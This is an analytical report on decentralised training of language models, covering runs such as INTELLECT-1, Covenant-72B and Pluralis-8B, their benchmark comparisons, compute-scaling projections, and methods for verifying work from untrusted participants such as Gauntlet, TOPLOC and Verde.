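Prime Intellect approved INTELLECT-1's participants in advance. Each node had eight H100s and could join or leave during the run. The chips were computing only 82% of the time because of long pauses for synchronisation.

The resulting model was about as good as expected for the computing power used to train it. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, INTELLECT-1 is level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time that was trained with a similar amount of computing power. But INTELLECT-1 has nearly seven times as many parameters, so it costs more to run for the same ability.

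Consilience 40B, from Nous Research, did much worse. Lidin and colleagues, who built Covenant-72B, tested both earlier models alongside their own and three models trained in conventional data centres, including K2 from the open research project LLM360. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of their seven tests. MMLU has exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. ARC-Challenge covers school science, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

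| Model | Trained | Estimated FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 6.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | in a data centre | 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience 40B | over the internet | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
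| K2 (65 billion) | in a data centre | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | in a data centre | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Adding computing power to a decentralised run does not guarantee a better model. Consilience 40B used nearly five times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests, and on MMLU it did no better than guessing. The cause cannot be determined from the scores alone. Unlike INTELLECT-1's nodes, Consilience 40B's exchanged compressed updates after every step. Its training text also included computer code and many languages besides English, and these tests do not measure skill in either. Lidin and colleagues describe the project as still in progress.

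### INTELLECT-2 and its successor

INTELLECT-2 is hard to compare with the other runs because it started from Alibaba's finished model and involved no pre-training. But it showed that more than 800 scattered nodes could do useful work on one model.

The number of nodes is a poor measure of how many people or companies took part, because one contributor can run many nodes. Import AI counted 18 contributors early on, and others may have joined later.

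Prime Intellect, one of the field's best-known companies, put its next model, INTELLECT-3, through a larger programme of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but this time it did the training in a centralised setting. Epoch AI thinks the run's success prepares the way for larger decentralised ones, because the same methods could work across scattered machines. They may, but INTELLECT-3 is not evidence that they do.

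### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was the first run of its size to be permissionless, meaning that anyone who met published technical conditions could take part. A validator's software scored the participants' work and selected which updates to use in each round. Covenant AI, the team behind the run, had previously trained models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on the Bittensor blockchain, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*.

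Each node needed at least eight B200 chips, which ruled out almost everyone with an ordinary computer. A full round of 20 nodes used at least 160. The nodes exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American internet company, rather than directly.

On average, 24.4 nodes were active and the validator used the work of 16.9. Lidin and colleagues kept more nodes active than they needed so that a replacement was ready whenever one dropped out. Some nodes also failed the quality checks. As a result, almost a third of the submitted updates never entered the model. The team reports that the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, but that figure does not reflect this waste.

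That percentage also does not measure how fast the chips worked. In each 20-minute training period, a node processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 word pieces long. That works out at about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for each B200, roughly a quarter of its rated 16-bit speed.

The run had about 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes each, so it would have taken about 91 days. That implies an average speed of 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole network. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the network's effective speed at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, which is 15 times higher and would have finished the run in about six days. Epoch AI's figure may be closer to the chips' theoretical speed than to the speed they achieved. If so, the largest data centres were several thousand times faster than this network, rather than the 300 times that Epoch AI calculated.

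Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants by the ID numbers that nodes register on the blockchain. They call this a lower bound because a number can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can hold several numbers, so fewer than 70 separate people or companies may have taken part. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) nevertheless describes them as more than 70 independent miners, Bittensor's word for paid contributors.

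The run also had fewer participants than the team had planned for. It needed longer to get through its training text, so the developers had to hold the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, steady for 13,500 steps. They had aimed to train on at least 1.2 trillion word pieces and finished with about 1.1 trillion.

### What Covenant-72B's scores can show

Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests and lost on five, mostly by small margins. It beat K2 on three and lost on four. Its training used less computing power than that of either model, and a little over half as much as LLaMA-2-70B's. These results are good evidence that participants who join and leave freely can train a large, competent model over the internet.

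The scores cannot show how much training over the internet reduced quality, because the models differ in too many other ways. LLaMA-2-70B should have benefited from training on almost twice as much text, and Covenant-72B may have benefited from a newer collection of web pages. Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in data and training recipe explain most of the gaps in both directions, and acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

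Covenant-72B overtook LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU because of a change in training data that had nothing to do with decentralisation. In the last phase of training, its developers used 14.2 billion word pieces of higher-quality material, just over 1% of the total. About a quarter of it was examples of instructions and responses, and the rest included mathematics, code and synthetic text. The model's MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%, which took it from three points behind LLaMA-2-70B to 1.5 points ahead. Its HellaSwag score fell slightly.

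Covenant AI then turned the model into a chatbot by training it outside the network on another 14.8 billion word pieces. The chatbot did better than those based on K2 and LLaMA-2-70B at following precise instructions and on a set of difficult mathematics problems. It did worse than the K2 chatbot on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%) and on a set of varied reasoning tasks (55.0% against 69.8%).

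None of these rivals was a leading model by the time Covenant-72B appeared. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026". He thought it was unusual because of how it was made.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research tried to involve people with much smaller machines. In 2025 it had trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers. For Pluralis-8B it again divided the model into stages. A participant needed one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200 Mbit/s connection and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The company excluded the most powerful data-centre chips to show that the system could work without them.

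Over 40 days, 330 nodes from 176 operators took part. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout. At this size, coordination limited the run more than the supply of willing participants did. Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and 208 of them got in at least once, after a typical wait of almost six hours. Pluralis admitted only about 60 outside nodes at a time, partly because copies of the same stage drift apart as their number grows.

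Many participants were probably not using home computers. Half of the nodes had more than 500 gigabytes of RAM, which is typical of a server. By late June, the most common GPU was the L40S, a data-centre model that Pluralis allowed as an exception. Some participants may also have shared an owner or hosting company. Around step 40,000, many nodes left at the same moment, and Avraham and colleagues suggest that an operator's decision, an outage at a provider or a network fault could have caused this. The model recovered within a few thousand steps.

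Pluralis also did much of the work itself. Outside participants could run only the five middle stages, which held 20 of the model's 32 main layers. The company ran the first and last stages on its own cloud machines. The table shows estimates of the work done in each part, calculated by multiplying the rated speed of its chips by the fraction of that speed they achieved. It covers steps 20,000 to 30,000, when the run was at its fastest.

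| Part of the model | Who ran it | Share of rated speed | Estimated share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8 Pluralis nodes | 10% | 16% |
| Five middle stages | 20 Pluralis nodes and about 60 outside nodes | 70% | 56% |
| Last stage | 16 Pluralis nodes | 20% | 29% |

The two stages that Pluralis ran alone therefore accounted for about 44% of the work. Pluralis also supplied a quarter of the nodes in the middle stages. If those nodes did a quarter of the work there, the company's share was about 58%. Its nodes had fast, reliable connections, so they may well have done more. Pluralis also ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps entirely on its own machines, which would bring its share of the whole run to about 62%.

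Pluralis's machines also did all the averaging of the different copies' weights, because an unreliable participant in that role could have disrupted everyone else. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", although they want later versions to work without a central organiser. Outsiders did perhaps two-fifths of the arithmetic, which is an achievement for single GPUs scattered across the internet, but Pluralis-8B does not show that they could have completed the run without the company.

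The run was 63% as efficient as a data centre. The model's quality is harder to judge because Avraham and colleagues, who set out to test the system, report a final loss of 2.41 but no benchmark scores. Their centralised comparison run covered only the first 27,000 steps.

Pluralis also stopped training the model early. It had planned the learning rate for 154,900 steps, enough to get through the whole dataset of 1.3 trillion word pieces, but ended the run after 60,000, when the rate was still above 60% of its peak. Developers normally lower the rate much further before they finish, because the small adjustments at the end tend to improve a model.

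### Claims of larger runs

Several groups have announced decentralised models with more parameters than Covenant-72B. Parameter count measures a model's size but not how much training it received, and even an untrained model with random weights can have a trillion parameters.

In March 2026, the blockchain company 0G Labs claimed that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with the telecommunications company China Mobile. According to MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), the system, DiLoCoX, communicated 357 times more efficiently than ordinary gradient averaging over connections of 1 Gbit/s. That figure doesn't measure how much computation went into training the model. A model of this size would have to train on about 750 billion word pieces to match the computation used for Covenant-72B. If it had trained on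 10 billion, the run would have used only about a tenth as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

It also matters who owned the machines. If 0G Labs and its partner supplied them all, the run was closer to distributed training than to training by a pool of independent contributors. 0G Labs has since begun to retrain the model in public and has promised to release its weights, its benchmark results and details of its training data. Those records would allow a proper comparison. For now, the claim to have trained the largest decentralised model rests on the parameter count.

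Macrocosmos, another developer on Bittensor, announced a model at the hundred-billion-parameter scale in *Orion-100B*. Its engineers had started work on the underlying system in April 2025 and launched a permissionless run targeting 15 billion parameters that June. They trained more than 750 small models along the way to test their methods. As with 0G Labs' model, ranking Orion-100B against Covenant-72B requires knowing both its size and how much text it was trained on.

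Covenant AI later broke with Bittensor, and a different kind of project, Teutonic, took over its part of the network. Teutonic's participants compete by training rival versions of the current best model. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, validators test each challenger on 10,000 samples of text, and the owner of the version with the lowest loss receives all the project's token payments until someone beats it. The contest began in April 2026 with a 0.9-billion-parameter model and has since produced one with 10 billion parameters, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

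Teutonic avoids the communication problem because each participant trains a complete model alone and passes it on only if it wins. But participants no longer combine their machines, so each attempt is limited to one participant's computing power. The work behind every losing attempt is wasted. Improvements can still build up from one winner to the next, but adding up all the participants' computing power would greatly overstate how much went into the final model.

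Teutonic's founder, known as Const, promised at the launch that the project would train a trillion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz noted that the plan coincided with a US regulator's review of a proposed investment fund for Bittensor's token, so the announcement may have served a financial purpose as well as a technical one. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a model card by greyAll, describes a smaller starting model with 110 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 7.3 billion for each word piece. The published weights were random because pre-training had not yet begun.

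## Could a decentralised network gather enough computing power to match the leading companies?

New methods may make a frontier-scale training run over the internet technically possible, but a decentralised network would still need enough chips. In December 2025 Epoch AI concluded that decentralised projects were unlikely to gather enough computing power for such a run this decade. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much as the largest known run, which produced xAI's Grok 4.

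### How long catching up would take

Between 2020 and 2025, the largest decentralised runs grew about 600,000-fold, or roughly twentyfold a year. Frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. Suppose the frontier run is *G* times as large as the largest decentralised run, decentralised runs grow by a factor *d* each year, and frontier runs grow by a factor *f*. After *t* years the gap is *G* × (*f*/*d*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The two are level when this equals 1, which gives

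$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln (d/f)} = \frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln (20/5)} = \frac{6.91}{1.39} \approx 5\ \text{years}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that a decentralised network would take five and a half years to catch up with the leading companies, which fits a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. The growth rates matter much more than the exact gap, since doubling the gap adds only six months. If decentralised growth falls from twentyfold to tenfold a year, the gap halves each year instead of shrinking by a factor of four, and catching up takes about eleven years.

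| Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Frontier grows 5-fold | Frontier grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10 years | 5 years |
| 5-fold | never | 10 years |

The bottom row is closest to recent experience, because decentralised runs grew only about fivefold a year between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. The right-hand column is also possible, because the leading developers cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

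If decentralised training runs grew twentyfold each year, they would be 3.2 million times larger after five years. A formula like this does not account for where the machines would come from.

### How large could a network become?

A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An H100 chip is rated at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second. If it achieves 30% of that, as Epoch AI assumes for a large data centre, about 100,000 H100s could finish the run in 100 days. A network of thousands of small nodes would need several times as many, because quality falls as the number of separate copies of the model rises. To judge whether anyone could assemble such a network, Epoch AI looked at the largest volunteer computing project, the machines behind Bitcoin, and the world's stock of AI chips.

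Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s at its peak in 2020, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days that comes to

$$2.43 \times 10^{18} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

about what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023, and a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's total. This is probably generous. The calculation assumes that every machine trains at full speed, and at 30% the total would be only 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The peak was also brief. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay arguing for decentralised training, puts it at 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s and acknowledges that the project's normal capacity was much lower. And protein simulation is far easier to divide among machines. On the other hand, a gaming GPU sold today is much faster than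 one from 2020, so the same number of volunteers could now contribute more.

Bitcoin pays its contributors, so it may be a better guide to what a commercial network could attract. Its "miners" compete for newly issued coins by running machines that guess the answers to numerical puzzles. Epoch AI estimates that the network's capacity would cost about $30 billion to build. It multiplied the network's total speed, 943 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, by the mining company IREN's estimate of $30 million for each exahash per second. The same money would pay for an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, six times the amount used to train Grok 4.

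Mining machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much equipment strangers will buy for a shared network when doing so is profitable. Long prefers to compare electricity use, which gives a far more impressive result. Bitcoin drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts.

The two methods give different answers because mining equipment is cheap for the power it uses. IREN's figures work out at about $2 million per megawatt, including the buildings. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, to cost $58 billion when complete and to supply 1,531 megawatts to its computers, which is about $38 million per megawatt. Filling 17 gigawatts with AI hardware at that price would cost around $650 billion. Bitcoin is good evidence that independent owners can find a great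 deal of electricity. Because AI hardware costs about nineteen times as much per megawatt, it is only weak evidence that they would pay to use that electricity for AI.

The world's stock of AI chips is by far the largest pool of computing power a decentralised network could draw on. In December 2025 Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest data centre held about 300,000, or less than 2%. Epoch AI suggested that a significant fraction of the rest could be idle for long periods, but did not measure how much. The count covers only what Epoch AI calls flagship AI chips, so it leaves out the gaming GPUs and laptops that many advocates want to use.

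By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and five American companies owned 71% of the total. Everyone else, including SpaceX, CoreWeave and the whole of China, owned the equivalent of about 5.8 million. A decentralised network as large as Colossus 2 was in mid-2026 would need almost a fifth of those.

A decentralised network would also have to outbid other customers for spare chips or settle for hours that nobody else wants. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. When SpaceX had spare capacity, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2.

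Epoch AI concluded from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Because they could also train for longer, their runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computing power. Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate, but its own figures imply a shorter period. The current rate is twentyfold a year, so runs would grow 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. The three-to-six-year estimate matches fourfold annual growth, which is the rate at which the gap with the leading companies is narrowing rather than the rate at which the networks are growing.

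The correction makes catching up look less likely. Even a network on Bitcoin's scale would reach its ceiling of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP more than two years before it would catch up under the five-year calculation. If the frontier kept growing fivefold, its largest run would by then use about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, some 16 times the network's ceiling.

### The frontier in 2026

The leading companies' data centres have grown quickly since Epoch AI made that estimate. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 set the record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. At Colossus 2's estimated cost, Bitcoin's $30 billion would now buy about 940,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than the number expected at that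 one site.

The largest AI data center by power capacity in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1,037 megawatts, compared with average use of about 800 megawatts in the city of San Diego. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with more than twice that capacity by 2028. A company may divide a site's capacity among many jobs instead of using it all for one training run.

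Chip production is growing at a similar pace. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was twice as much as in the previous quarter, and equal to a tenth of all the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

The change in the gap between individual training runs is harder to estimate. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, and by that measure Covenant-72B would be a thousand times smaller. But leading companies publish little about their training, so larger runs have probably gone unrecorded. If the largest run of 2026 was five times the size of Grok 4, in line with the trend, the gap is about 5,000-fold, and decentralised runs would take about six years to close it even if they grew twentyfold a year.

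### What better algorithms cannot supply

The scarcity of AI chips limits a decentralised network whatever training method it uses. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, that they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and that demand still exceeds supply. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy, and a specialised packaging process that joins the chip to the memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025. A network of independent owners has to wait for finished chips and compete with the world's largest companies to buy them.

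GPU prices limit who can contribute. An Nvidia rack of 72 recent GPUs costs about $3 million, or $42,000 per GPU. At that price, the eight GPUs that each Covenant-72B node needed would cost more than $300,000.

People already own consumer hardware, but it is slow and uses more electricity for the same work. Gensyn's *GPT@home*, another essay in favour of decentralised training, reports that Folding@home drew on 2 million devices, so each contributed about 1.2 trillion operations per second on average. One H100 can do about 990 trillion at 16-bit precision, roughly as much as 800 of those devices. If each device used only 50 watts, the 800 would draw 40 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 kilowatts for the H100. The true difference today is smaller, because the two speed figures use different number formats and a modern gaming GPU is far faster than the average device of 2020. Long, who is optimistic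 about consumer hardware, concedes that many small nodes may do less computing per watt than a data centre.

A slow network cannot match the leading companies by training a model for several years. Training runs rarely last longer than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because the hardware and methods become outdated, leaving the model obsolete on release. Extending a run from 100 days to six months less than doubles the total computing.

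The final training run is also only part of the work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, and that most of the research and training share went to experiments in 2024. Developers test many training recipes at small scale before a large run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas calls these experiments essential, because a company wants to know that its method is right before it spends heavily. A decentralised project with only enough chips for one enormous run would have to guess which recipe to use.

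Grok 4 shows why that would be risky. It used more data in pre-training than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers attribute this to weaker algorithms. Data quality also matters, as the late jump in Covenant-72B's MMLU score showed.

Someone also has to choose that data and design the experiments, and researchers who do this well are expensive. Epoch AI recounts that when Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered them enormous pay packages. He also promised them plenty of computing power. Open projects do attract talented people, and they publish results that others can build on, but they would find it hard to match either offer.

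### Large companies can link their own sites

Low-communication training also helps the companies that already own the chips, though they can join distant data centres without it because they can afford to build much faster connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread one 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity.

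The example model has 72 trillion parameters and learns from 2,000 trillion word pieces. At 1.1 billion word pieces per step, training takes about 1.8 million steps, so a 100-day run allows 4.8 seconds for each. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network joins the sites in a ring. It carries 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, 100 million times as much as a 60 Mbit/s home connection. Signals take about 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring, and a full exchange of gradients takes about 220 milliseconds. Even if all the chips stopped to wait, the exchange would lengthen training by less than 5%.

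This network would cost about $410 million, mostly for laying fibre, while the computers alone would cost around $150 billion. The company could therefore synchronise its sites after every step, as in an ordinary data centre, for less than 1% of the project's cost. If it used DiLoCo and synchronised every 100 steps, it would need far less traffic.

The plan is hypothetical, and the power plants' operators might not agree to lend so much capacity. But companies have tried the approach on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

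Epoch AI still expects companies to build the largest single sites they can, since every extra location adds permits, possible failures and engineering work. It expects them to link sites mainly when no single place can supply enough electricity. Linking sites removes a limit that might otherwise have slowed companies down and given decentralised networks time to catch up.

The methods do matter more to outsiders in one sense, because a network joined by ordinary internet connections cannot train a leading model without them, while a large company can. But they only help the network use the chips it has, and Transformer reports that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model, however many sites they spread them over.

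### The optimists' replies

Long and Gensyn both write for companies trying to build decentralised networks. Gensyn argues that Folding@home's size was limited because volunteers donated their computing power and paid for their own electricity, and that a network that pays contributors could grow much larger, as Bitcoin did. This is a fair objection to treating Folding@home's size as an upper limit, but its strength depends on whether the network can earn enough, or sell enough tokens, to cover the cost of AI chips.

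Long argues that scattered machines also save money, because owners can put them beside cheap sources of energy, such as landfill gas or surplus renewable power, and avoid the cooling that Long says accounts for about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses. The saving on cooling looks smaller compared with the best data centres. Epoch AI assumes that companies such as Google and Amazon need only about 20% more power at peak than their computers use, to cover cooling and everything else in the building. Cheap energy is a stronger argument, although putting a group of GPUs beside a landfill amounts to building a small data centre, and somebody would still have to buy the chips.

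Long considers scale more important than cost. Long argues that people will pay for the best model even if it was expensive to train, and that decentralised networks will eventually produce it because they can assemble several orders of magnitude more computing power than any company. More than two years later, the largest decentralised run with published figures is still about a thousandth the size of the largest known frontier run. That doesn't prove Long wrong about the distant future, but no evidence so far supports the prediction.

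Changes in how companies train models may help the networks more. A growing share of the work is reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training text, which networks could do without faster connections. They would still need the chips, and large companies would benefit from the same flexibility.

The case for decentralised training is stronger if the goal is a model of fixed quality rather than one at the frontier. Training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips has grown by 49% a year, which halves the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing about every 21 months. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computing needed. Decentralised runs would reach the size of Grok 4's training run by about mid-2028 if they grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, or by mid-2030 if they grew fivefold.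 The network would have to be far larger than Folding@home but could be smaller than Bitcoin.

Such a model would still be useful after the leading companies had moved on. Long points out that many valuable tools, such as voice-cloning software and image generators for specialised fields, need much less than a frontier model. A network can start by adapting existing open-weight models and attract more machines as its products improve. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks can match the frontier, but it expects them to trail by a modest distance and perhaps to produce larger open models than would otherwise exist.

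Their closest competitors would then be the companies that already publish their models' weights. From January to June 2026, the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Covenant-72B performed at about the level of a model from 2023. As long as those companies keep publishing, a decentralised model has to improve a great deal before people would choose it for its abilities. A decentralised model would matter much more if those companies stopped publishing.

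## How can a network check work done by strangers?

Anyone who pays strangers for computing has to plan for faulty machines and dishonest participants. A participant may claim pay for work it never did, or promise one model and serve a cheaper one. In a joint training run, it may also try to corrupt the model.

Customers already face similar problems with companies they know by name. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. Anthropic took weeks to notice a bug that stopped its service from choosing the most likely words, which caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to English questions.

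The obvious check is to have a second machine repeat the work. That doubles the amount of computation, and two machines that both do the work properly may still get different results. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among many parallel units, and different chips split them differently. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large model gave 80 different answers when it was asked the same question 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off.

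### Scoring an update by its effect

Gauntlet, the system that selected updates for Covenant-72B, avoids repeating a participant's work. A validator tests whether the participant's update makes the model better. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, define the score of participant *p* as

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D).$$

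Here *θ* is the current set of weights, *Δ*<sub>p</sub> is the proposed update, and *L* is the model's loss on a sample of text *D*. A positive score means the update improved the model's predictions. The number *β* makes the trial step smaller than a normal training step, because larger steps gave less consistent rankings.

Scores vary widely from round to round, and a validator has time to test only a few participants. It therefore ranks the ones it tests and keeps a long-running rating for each participant, much as chess federations do. In Gauntlet's first live run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters, validators could test five participants per round. The run combined the updates from the 15 participants with the highest overall scores.

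A participant could still copy someone else's good update, or register two accounts and submit the same work twice. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text to train on. The validator calculates LossScore once on that text and once on text the participant did not receive. An honest participant's update should help more with the assigned text, while a copied update should help about equally with both. Each comparison counts as +1 or −1 towards a running average,

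$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{random}})\big),$$

where *γ* sets how slowly old results fade. The validator multiplies the rating by this average, so a copier's score drifts towards zero.

Quicker tests cover more participants, checking that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and that the participant's copy of the model is no more than about three steps out of date. Each failure reduces *μ* by a quarter. Gauntlet also limits the damage a single huge update could do. The first run rescaled all updates to the same size before averaging them, and Lidin and colleagues scaled Covenant-72B's updates relative to the median size.

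These checks take little computation, because the validator measures the loss four times for each participant it tests, on small samples, and measuring loss takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on the same text. But a good score does not show how a participant produced an update. This is partly deliberate, since Gauntlet rewards people who find better ways to train. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious participants may escape detection and that a bad update can do harm before its sender's score falls. The scores also depend on the validators being honest, so it matters who appoints them.

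For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues also describe a single gatekeeper service that verifies a machine's software package before admitting it.

### Spot checks on a model's answers

Someone who serves a model can save money by substituting a smaller one or storing its weights in fewer bits. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, present Prime Intellect's method for catching this:

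1. While the model writes, the provider looks at the activations in its last layer after every 32 word pieces and picks out the 128 largest.
2. The provider packs their values and positions into a fingerprint of 258 bytes and sends it with the answer.
3. A checker runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model. This is much faster than writing the answer one word piece at a time.
4. The checker compares its activations with the fingerprint and allows for small rounding differences. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in scale, or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

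TOPLOC uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. In tests across different GPUs and software, honest answers had at most 28 mismatches, while a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 and using the wrong model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests. They chose the limits for accepting an answer after studying the honest results, which made errors less likely, but the gap between honest and altered answers is wide. The gap is much narrower between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same model, and slight changes to the weights or instructions are also harder to detect.

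Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in the INTELLECT-2 run. Making the fingerprints slowed providers by about 1%, and trusted validators checked a random selection of the work. A provider whose work failed lost money and its place in the run. *INTELLECT-2* reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than writing the answers. Karvonen and colleagues report a smaller advantage, with checking covering three to five times as much text per second as writing. The figures may differ because a busy provider uses its chips more efficiently by writing many answers at once.

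A more basic weakness of TOPLOC is that a fingerprint shows only that the promised model processed a text, not that it generated it. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run the promised one over it once. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked whether the promised model would plausibly have generated those words, and whether an answer had stopped suspiciously early.

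DiFR addresses the weakness by having the provider and the checker use the same seed, the starting number from which a computer generates random numbers. Language models usually use such numbers to choose each word piece partly by chance, so with the same seed, the provider and the checker should make nearly the same choices. In tests, more than 98% of word pieces matched exactly. After 300 word pieces, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, and the provider didn't have to send any extra data.

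Small changes are harder to detect when the provider and checker use different chips. DiFR is also better at detecting a provider that regularly cheats than one that alters a single answer. Like TOPLOC, it requires a checker with the model's weights. This is easy for open-weight models, but users of private models must rely on a checker the developer trusts with the weights.

### Disputes settled by a referee

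Gensyn's Verde system gives the same job to at least two providers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how a referee with little computing power can settle a disagreement between them.

During training, each provider saves the model's state at intervals and calculates a hash of it, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. If the final results differ, the referee compares the hashes to find the first interval in which they diverge. The providers rerun that interval, saving more often, and repeat this process until the referee has narrowed the dispute to one training step. They then compare hashes for every operation within that step, and the referee repeats only the first operation on which they disagree to see who was wrong. With 20 saved states per run, the providers rerun less than 6% of the training.

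This works only if honest providers get identical results, so Gensyn wrote software called RepOps that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. RepOps slows the chips down because they can't always use the fastest order. On one type of data-centre GPU, running an 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer and fine-tuning it took 126% longer. Two providers together therefore use about 4 times the normal GPU time to run the model and 4.5 times to fine-tune it. To train a smaller model on an older GPU, they use 9.5 times the normal GPU time.

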